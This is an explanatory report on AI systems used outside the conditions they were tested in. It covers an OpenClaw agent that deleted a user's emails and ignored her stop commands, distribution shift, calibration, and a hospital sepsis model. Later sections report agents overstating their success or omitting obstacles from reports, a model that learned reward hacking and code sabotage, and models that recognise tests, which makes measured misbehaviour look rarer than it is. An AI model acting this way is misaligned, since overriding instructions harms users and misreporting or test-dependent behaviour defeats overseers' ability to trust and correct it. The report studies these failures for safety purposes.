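# Autonomous AI Outside Its Tested Conditions: Overconfidence, Deployment Standards and Limits on Use

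## What it means to use an AI system outside the conditions it was tested in

Developers test an artificial intelligence (AI) system under a limited set of conditions, such as the roads of one city or the patients of one hospital, and people then use it in different conditions. The test results may not carry over, and often nobody has checked. This problem occurs in driving, medicine, public administration, defence and office software, and is more serious when the system acts without a person's approval. A well-documented case from February 2026 involved an email inbox.

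Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. It uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, running commands on the user's computer and taking instructions through chat apps. For weeks it had worked well on a small test inbox, which Yue called her "toy inbox". Then she connected her real inbox and asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts of 23 February and described her screenshot of the conversation. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, she told the agent to stop three times, the last time writing "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept issuing commands to trash old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed the processes.

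Yue's explanation involves a feature called compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that when a conversation nears this limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary and keeps recent ones intact. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost her instruction to wait as a result. When another user asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose, she called it a rookie mistake. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the rest of her answer: "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks."

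Some details remain unsettled. The figure of "hundreds" of emails comes from the agent's apology, which appears in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. The agent also wrote in the apology that it remembered the instruction. This fits poorly with the compaction explanation, but Yue's question had just repeated the instruction, and a language model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence. In posts reported by Windows Central, Yue also said she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files but might have missed one.

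An experiment makes her explanation more credible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox task with nearly the same instruction. They let the session grow past 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), compacted it, and then sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. In wider tests across compaction methods, only 17% of such user constraints survived on average. In one set of tool-use sessions, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the sessions grew. Good behaviour in short sessions is therefore poor evidence of how an agent will behave in long ones.

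### The validated, permitted and actual domains

Three sets of conditions need separate names. The first is the **validated domain**, the conditions in which there is evidence that the system performs well enough. For Yue's agent this was a small inbox, apparently too small to cause trouble with compaction. The agent's weeks of success were real evidence, but only about that inbox.

The **permitted domain** is the conditions in which a developer, regulator or contract allows the system to be used. OpenClaw's permitted domain was wide. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes the first sentence of the product's website, which begins "Clears your inbox" and sets no limit on the inbox's size. The **actual domain** is the conditions in which people use the system. Once Yue connected her own account, OpenClaw's actual domain included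 a very large inbox of mail she cared about.

Yue broke none of the developer's rules, because her use was inside the permitted domain, but it was outside the validated one. A hospital that uses a diagnostic tool on children when the manufacturer supplies it for adults has left the permitted domain and probably the validated one too. A company may also breach a licence by using software in an excluded country where the software has passed thorough tests. This is a legal problem, but the evidence is sound. The problem discussed here begins when either the permitted or the actual domain is wider than the validated one. If only the permitted domain is too wide, there may be no failures for a while because users may happen to stay within the validated domain, but the rules still allow the next user to leave it.

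The security guidance on OpenClaw's documentation site describes the software as "both a product and an experiment". It advises users to start with the smallest access that works, then "widen it as you gain confidence". The wording was the same the day before the incident, and Yue did more or less what it advises. This advice makes the user's confidence the test for widening access, which is a weakness because users can gain confidence from evidence gathered in the wrong conditions.

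Different bodies can also define the permitted domain of the same software differently. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*, published in May 2026 by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises individuals against using the open-source version of the agent for financial transactions or for handling sensitive personal data. That advice would cover many real inboxes, but it is not binding and came three months too late to help Yue. Engineers call a written list of the operating conditions a system is designed for an operational design domain, and OpenClaw's front-page promise fell far short of that.

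### Distribution shift

Researchers study the technical side of the problem as **distribution shift**, a difference between the data or situations a system was trained and tested on and those it meets in use. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally. If X is the input and Y is the correct answer, shift means that the joint distribution P(X, Y) differs between the training cases and the cases in use. This distribution equals P(X) × P(Y given X) and also P(Y) × P(X given Y), and the standard forms of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

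When the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same, the change is usually called covariate shift. Liu and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. A painted chair is still a chair, and people recognise it easily, but the classifier's accuracy drops.

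Label shift is a change in the base rates, P(Y). Some answers become more or less common, while the cases belonging to each answer look the same as before. Suppose a spam filter catches 90% of junk mail and wrongly flags 5% of genuine mail. In an account where half the messages are junk, about 95 of every 100 flagged messages are junk. In an account where one message in a hundred is junk, only about 15 of every 100 flagged messages are, even though the filter's error rates for junk and genuine mail are unchanged.

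The *relation between input and correct answer*, P(Y given X), can change, so that the same input calls for a different answer. For example, advertisements from estate agents are junk to most people until they start looking for a flat. Liu and colleagues separately treat a related failure, in which a model has learned a correlation that held in the training data but had no causal basis and no longer holds in use.

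Some of these forms are easier to notice than others. Someone who sees only the incoming cases can tell that they look unusual, but cannot tell that the right answers have changed without having those answers, which are often missing or late once the system is in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls the assumption that only the inputs have changed very strong and untestable. It regards the untestability as particularly worrying for safety because a system that relies on the assumption may fail silently.

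"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did much to set out distribution shift as a safety problem. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which could do a lot of harm in an office by using the harsh materials that suit a factory floor. Amodei and colleagues want a system in new conditions to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. They write that most machine learning systems come with an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which good performance is assured only if the training and test distributions are identical. That condition is hard to check and rarely holds.

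Old test results can sometimes be converted into an estimate for the new conditions. If only the inputs have changed, a tester can weight each old example by its probability in the new conditions divided by its probability in the old ones, then recompute the error rate. Amodei and colleagues note that the variance of this estimate becomes very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close together. The method cannot work when the old data contain no examples of the new kind. If Yue's toy inbox never produced a session long enough to be compacted, she could not have predicted the agent's behavior after compaction by reweighting the results from those weeks. Her case also shows that new inputs can activate a different part of the software, so the test conditions for an agent include the length of the session as well as the kind of task.

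### Autonomous use

**Autonomous use** is use in which the system's actions take effect without a person approving each one. The term describes how a system is used, so the same software may be autonomous in one setting and advisory in another. Yue had asked for advice, but the use became autonomous without any decision on her part when the agent stopped waiting for approval.

Removing the approval step makes a wrong assumption about the conditions more harmful. If a person approves each action, a mistaken belief that the agent can handle a large inbox only wastes some time on bad suggestions, and the person can see the mistake before anything happens. Without that step, the person sees the error only through its effects, and by then the agent may have repeated it many times. The person can still interrupt the agent, but only by noticing in time and having a stop command that works. Yue noticed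 within minutes, but her stop commands did not work. Amodei and colleagues draw the same contrast at a larger scale, arguing that systems that only output recommendations have relatively limited potential to cause harm, whereas a system that directly controls an industrial process can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

An approval step helps only if it keeps working under the conditions in which the system is used. Yue's approval step was an instruction in a conversation, and Wang and colleagues found that even when the instruction was restated in the first message after compaction, unapproved deletions occurred in 13 of 100 sessions. According to the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's guidance, the software runs commands on the user's machine without approval prompts by default. IMDA recommends enforcing approval through system-level controls where possible, such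 as permission gates, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. It also recommends testing the approval step in long, multi-step tasks. Approval reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since the person reviewing requests may approve them without scrutiny, a habit known as automation bias.

### Warranted and unwarranted confidence

Yue used the word "overconfident", which needs a definition that does not depend on how things turned out. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) provides most of one. In its account, people always trust an AI system to do something in particular, such as be accurate or keep data private, and this is called a contract. The contract includes a context, since a medical classifier may do well on samples like those in its training set and poorly on others. A system is trustworthy with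 respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person's trust is *warranted* if that capability causes it, and *unwarranted* otherwise.

We can test what causes a person's trust by imagining that the system got worse at keeping the contract and asking whether the trust would fall. If a user trusts a prediction tool because its interface looks polished, that trust would survive a collapse in the tool's accuracy, so it is unwarranted. Yue's confidence in the agent on the toy inbox was warranted, because she was watching and would have trusted it less had it started deleting things there. Her confidence on the real inbox was unwarranted, because her weeks of experience would have looked the same whether the agent was excellent at keeping an instruction through compaction or could not do it at all.

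A system can therefore succeed even when confidence in it is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues note that people may place unwarranted trust in a trustworthy system, which then performs as they hoped. An untrustworthy system can also succeed by luck. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the instruction survived compaction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Of the 75 sessions in which the agent lost the instruction, 28 ended in unapproved deletions and 47 ended with nothing deleted. A user who looked only at the mailbox would have thought the agent was following the instruction in those 47 sessions. At a failure rate of 30%, a user has roughly a one-in-three chance of getting through three such sessions without a deletion, and would then probably feel reassured.

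**Unwarranted confidence**, as the term is used from here on, means reliance on a system that exceeds what the evidence for the conditions at hand supports. This puts the weight on evidence where Jacovi and colleagues put it on causes, and it applies to organisations as well as to individual users. The two ideas meet over testing. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust based on a system's observed behaviour is in essence trust in the evaluation, and that the evaluation deserves it only if its cases match those the user will later depend on. (Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right, is a related but narrower notion.)

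### Developer, deployer and operator

Amodei and colleagues wrote for researchers, and most of their remedies are technical, such as better detection of unfamiliar inputs or more varied training data. But the problem is also one of governance, because usually no single party knows enough to say whether a given use lies inside the validated domain. The **developer** builds the system and knows what the tests covered and how the system works internally. The **deployer** is the organisation that puts the system to use, and it knows, or can find out, where the system will be used and what consequences a failure there would have. The **operator** is the person who runs or supervises the system, sees what it does from hour to hour, and is often the first to meet a case nobody planned for.

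In the inbox case, Yue both deployed and operated the agent. The AI Incident Database lists her as the deployer and names Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, among the developers. Development was also divided, because OpenClaw typically relies on a language model from another company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenClaw's developers knew, and had documented, that long sessions trigger compaction, in which the agent summarises the conversation. According to The Daily Star, users had reported on the project's GitHub page that they had lost days of an agent's context this way. Yue knew how large her inbox was. Anyone who put these two facts together would have had reason to ask what happens to an instruction when the agent summarises the conversation that contains it.

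This division of knowledge also makes responsibility hard to assign. Ahmed asks whether the user or the developer should answer for an agent's mistake, and cites Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, who says technology companies have too often escaped responsibility by blaming the algorithm. Crawford wants an end-to-end audit that shows what went wrong and who was responsible. Such an audit comes after the damage, so to prevent the damage, the deployer has to learn from the developer which conditions the tests covered and compare them with its own before anyone switches off the approval step.

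## Why systems fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions

A deployer that has not compared its own conditions with the tested ones will usually get no warning from the system when they differ. People working beyond their experience often hesitate or ask for help, and a supervisor can see it, but a machine-learning system's reported confidence usually stays high even as its performance falls in unfamiliar conditions. The fall in performance and the high confidence have different causes. If only performance fell, the harm would be much smaller, because the system would report low confidence in the cases it was likely to get wrong, and a person could check those.

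### Cues that hold only in the training data

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the correct answers in a collection of examples. It rewards any cue that helps, even one unrelated to why the answer is correct. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) recounts the example of a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous. The ink was excellent evidence in those photographs because it reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have rested on information the photograph did not contain. In a clinic, the network is supposed to help the doctor reach that judgement, so nobody has drawn the ink yet.

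The usual test does not reveal this reliance on ink. Developers set aside some examples at random before training and measure the model's accuracy on them afterwards. These examples come from the same collection as the training photographs, ink included, so the network can score well by looking for ink. The score is correct for photographs of that kind. But the network has been validated only on lesions that a doctor has already assessed, so the clinic's new patients are outside its validated domain.

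D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. The best possible score on the training data requires the misleading cue, so any successful training run will produce a model that uses it. A developer who knows about the ink can, for instance, collect photographs from several settings and look for cues that predict cancer in all of them.

### Underspecification

Another problem, which D'Amour and colleagues named **underspecification**, remains even with better data. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out examples. The researchers compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations.

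Suppose the quantity to predict, y, always equals a measurement x1. In the training data, a second measurement, x2, happens to equal x1 in every example. The model computes w1 × x1 + w2 × x2, with the weights w1 and w2 learned in training. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, so a model that uses only the right measurement, with weights (1, 0), gets the same score as one that uses only the wrong measurement, with weights (0, 1).

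The starting weights determine which of the equally accurate models training produces. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Because the two measurements, x1 and x2, are identical in every training example, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays constant. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), while a run that starts at (−0.3, 0.5) ends at (0.1, 0.9). Developers normally pick the starting weights at random. The two finished models give the same outputs on held-out examples from the same source. But if x1 reads 1 and x2 reads 0 in use, and the correct answer is 1, the first model outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0.1.

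Large neural networks have millions or billions of weights, which leaves far more room for underspecification, where models that perform equally well on held-out data behave differently in other conditions. D'Amour and colleagues trained production-grade systems repeatedly, varying only choices that left held-out performance unchanged, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to check a particular behaviour. They found evidence of underspecification in every application they examined, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Stress-test performance varied between the models, which is how the researchers distinguished underspecification from structural failure, where identically trained models should share a defect.

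A good test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. If the developer retrains it with the same data and settings, the new version may get the same overall test score but behave differently in a hospital or on a road.

Stress tests can expose some of these differences. The tester can compare scores across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types, or use data from another instrument. The tester can also change a detail that shouldn't affect the output, such as by adding ink to a photograph of a harmless mole, and see whether the output changes. This last kind of test requires somebody to think of the right detail to change. D'Amour and colleagues also found signs that developers can push a model towards the right cues without losing accuracy on held-out data.

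### How base rates change the meaning of an alarm

Label shift made the spam filter discussed earlier less reliable even though its error rates stayed the same. In medicine, the same effect changes how staff should treat an alarm.

A hypothetical diagnostic system raises an alarm for 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 95% of people who don't (its specificity). The developer tests it in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease and 180 of them trigger an alarm, as do 40 of the 800 patients without the disease. So 180 of the 220 alarms are correct, or about 82%.

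A general hospital then uses the same system on patients of whom 1% have the disease. Among 1,000 patients, 10 are ill and 9 trigger an alarm, but 5% of the 990 healthy patients do as well, which is about 50 people. Only about 15% of the alarms are now true. The general formula for this share, the **positive predictive value**, is:

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

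An alarm multiplies the odds of disease by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, wherever the system is used. In the specialist clinic, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 4.5 to 1. In the general hospital, they start at 1 to 99 and rise only to 18 to 99.

The developer could accurately report the same sensitivity and specificity in both places, and the alarm would look the same on the screen. A doctor who learned in the specialist clinic that alarms are usually right would be wrong about most of them in the general hospital. Staff who move from the hospital to the clinic may make the opposite mistake and trust the absence of an alarm too much. About one in 940 patients without an alarm has the disease in the hospital, compared with one in 39 in the clinic.

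### The Epic Sepsis Model

All of these problems can occur together, as they did in a hospital model for predicting sepsis. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Early treatment matters, but the early symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software to more than half of US hospitals, built the model to calculate a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

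In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine published an external validation of the model, a test by people other than the developer on patients the developer had not used. They analyzed scores the model had already produced for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%.

The Michigan team measured discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk, with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The team found 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

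At the alert threshold the team studied, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. The model also added little to what doctors were already doing, because it identified only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, who had not received antibiotics in time.

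Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after clinicians had acted. Both results may be accurate for their own conditions, but a hospital buying an early warning system needs a result like the Michigan team's. The tested conditions include how a correct answer is defined and when the model has to give it.

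Later research suggested that the sepsis model, as with the surgical ink, was relying on a clue left by clinicians. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an evaluation on 77,000 hospitalised adults, of whom nearly 5% had sepsis. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, the corresponding author, suspects that some of the health data encoded clinicians' own suspicions. A blood test or an antibiotic order predicts sepsis well because a doctor already thinks the patient has it.

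The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several medical conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It used a different type of model and could be adjusted to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version beat the original at every site and on every measure, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

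| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The model ranked patients most accurately at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alarms there were true than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The score threshold matters just as much in practice. If the University of Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and nothing on the screen would have shown that the threshold was wrong.

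All four sites had adjusted the model to their own patients before using it, so these results do not show how it performs without that step. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the unadjusted version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The usual method gave an apparently excellent AUROC of 0.86. It compares each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset with other patients' highest score over the whole stay, so it relies on knowing when sepsis began, which no clinician knows at the time.

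The researchers also tested, hour by hour, whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC dropped to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce the nuisance, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Wong and colleagues' four sites did better on a similar hourly measure, at 0.75 or more, and the local adjustment may be part of the reason.

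Epic told Wong and colleagues that as of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version of its model for real-time prediction. More than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Epic's score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a probability, so a score of 37 does not specify how likely the patient is to have sepsis. Many other systems report probabilities, and researchers can check the **calibration** of those probabilities. A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level, the probability that it is right equals the confidence it reports. For example, 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence should be correct.

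No one can check this for a single answer, so researchers group answers into bands. **Expected calibration error** (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, with each band weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

The invented figures below describe a classifier that gives 100 answers under its test conditions and 100 in a new setting, with the same confidence in both.

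| Confidence band | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy in tests | Gap | Accuracy in new setting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 45% | 15 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 50% | 30 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 94% | 2 | 70% | 26 |

In the tests, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 percentage points. In the new setting, it is 0.2 × 15 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 26 = 25 points. Overall accuracy has fallen from 80% to 59%, while average confidence has stayed at 84%. An operator who sends every answer below 90% confidence to a person would have let through 3 errors in the tests, but would now let through 15.

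A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still not be useful. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Good confidence estimates also need discrimination, which means they tend to be lower for the cases the system gets wrong. Like any test score, an ECE is evidence only about the conditions in which it was measured.

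### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) shows mathematically why a neural network's confidence can stay high on inputs unlike anything in its training data. An image classifier computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into percentages with a function called softmax. With two possible answers, the result depends only on the gap between their scores: confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)). A gap of 2 gives 88% confidence, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

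The proof covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common component that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays within a single region. The scores then change linearly, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, and confidence approaches 100%. Under mild conditions on the weights, this happens in almost every direction.

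So the network becomes most confident about inputs arbitrarily far from its training data. Real images have a maximum brightness and can't be scaled up without limit, so the theorem does not predict what happens with an ordinary unfamiliar photograph. It does show that softmax confidence measures how clearly an input falls on one side of a boundary the network learned from other inputs, not how far the input is from the training data. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise, which helped in their experiments.

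In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, also from 2019, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues measured the effect under more realistic shifts. They compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data. For images, they added blur, noise and other corruptions at increasing strength. As the shift grew, accuracy fell and calibration got worse, whichever method they used.

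Models that were well calibrated on ordinary test data were not reliably well calibrated on shifted data. One popular remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a single number chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out examples. It worked well on unshifted data but lost much of its benefit as the shift grew. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, also became less calibrated, but they deteriorated least. Underspecification helps explain their advantage, because models that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones, and averaging their predictions then lowers the confidence.

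### Overconfidence in language models and agents

Unlike the image classifiers of 2019, a language model can report its confidence in words or as a number when asked. In principle, it could take into account that a task is unfamiliar. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that models can do this to some extent but still predict success far too often.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examines models that estimate probabilities for individual cases without examples to learn from. The models' ratings of their own skill at a task were comparatively unreliable predictors of how well they would do. Performance varied widely even between tasks defined on the same dataset, so success on one question about a group of people was poor evidence of success on another. The individual estimates were usually badly calibrated, but models tended to be more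 accurate on cases where they gave more extreme probabilities, so users could leave the cases with less extreme estimates to a person.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict, before attempting a task, whether they would succeed. On 1,140 short programming tasks, every model overestimated its success rate. Most were still better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend towards less overconfidence.

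In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts, which paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failed one. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that judged its own ability perfectly would accept only that half and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered, while a model that accepted everything would earn nothing. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Some models, including several Claude Sonnet versions and GPT-4.5, became choosier after failing and earned much more. Others, such as GPT-4.1, barely changed, and every model continued to predict success more than half the time.

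Experience within a task did not reliably reduce overconfidence either. When Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of longer programming jobs, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

It is less obvious what confidence should refer to for an agent. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines it as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened up to the current step. Whether the current step is correct is often ill-defined, since several different steps may lead to a solution. This definition also suits an operator, who mainly wants to know whether to let the agent continue.

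In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured AI agents' confidence on 100 difficult software tasks. One agent wrote a patch, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that it was correct. The second agent could read the code but could not run it. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but 35% of the patches were correct. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77% and 22% were correct. With Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate was 61% and 27% were correct.

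The estimates were also poor at separating good patches from bad ones. After a review, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, close to chance. Estimates made before work began were slightly better for all three models, though the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and correctly named the main difficulty, while another estimated 82% after seeing a wrong patch.

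Asking several models offers little protection. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Telling the models to look for bugs when reviewing patches worked better, reducing the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad patches almost equally. Kaddour and colleagues reduced that model's ECE to 0.01 just by fitting a correction to the known outcomes. Such a correction needs results from the conditions in which the agent will work, and the 2019 experiments give reason to doubt that it would still work if those conditions changed.

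These experiments show that capable agents can be highly confident and still fail often, so an operator cannot use an agent's confidence as a warning without first checking how well it matches the agent's results. The experiments do not isolate the effect of distribution shift, because they did not compare the same agents on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The software tasks were hard, and newer models would solve more of them, which would narrow the gap between confidence and success if stated confidence stayed the same.

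The same pattern appears in what agents write while they work. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent trying to improve a machine-learning method. The agent wrote in its log that the "pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the existing method it was meant to beat. It made similarly optimistic forecasts after changing code or launching a job, without running basic checks. When results were poor, it blamed the settings or the length of training.

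Sometimes an AI system's final report leaves out a problem the system encountered. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

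Better signals may exist inside the models. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted agents' success from the network's internal activity and did better than methods that used only the output. They worked with fairly small models on three kinds of coding task. A predictor like this also learns from examples, so it has its own validated domain, as do the detectors that some systems use to flag unfamiliar inputs.

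### When behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

So far the question has been whether a system can do a task in new conditions. Developers of the most capable language models also test whether a model behaves well, for example whether it follows rules when breaking them would be easier. A model may behave well in tests but not elsewhere, even if it is able to do so in both.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published a clear example in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training in a way the developers did not intend, such as making a program pass its checks without solving the problem. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on coding exercises from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat on the exercises, and it also began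 to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, including cooperating with malicious requests and attempting to sabotage code.

The researchers then gave the model standard safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that also resembled chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked. In this report's terms, agentic work was outside the validated domain shared by the training and the tests.

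The study shows that a model can do well on one kind of task and still have a problem on another. More varied safety training was among the remedies that worked, which fits the explanation that the original training covered too narrow a range of situations. The study does not show how often reward hacking happens in released products, because the researchers deliberately set up the conditions for it.

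Tests can also mislead if the model can detect that it is being tested, because its behaviour may depend on this, much as the skin classifier's diagnosis depended on ink. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks but never when it detects a test. If it identifies 40% of the test cases as tests, the measured rate will be 0.6%, which is a fair guide to the real rate. If it identifies 95%, the measured rate will be 0.05%, a twentieth of the real rate. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in that figure but would not correct the underestimate.

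Successive models have shown signs of recognising tests. In October 2025, Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. According to Forkast, the evaluation company Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November.

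A model may recognise a test because the scenario is artificial, but recognition alone does not show that its behaviour changed. To show that, researchers have to compare cases that differ only in how much they look like a test. Counts of how often models recognise tests may also be too low, because they can depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, which may not include everything that influences its answer.

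OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. In the change log for 9 September, it acknowledged that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and asked readers to weigh the test results together with the remaining failures, the evidence of test awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

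## Why people trust a system beyond what has been tested

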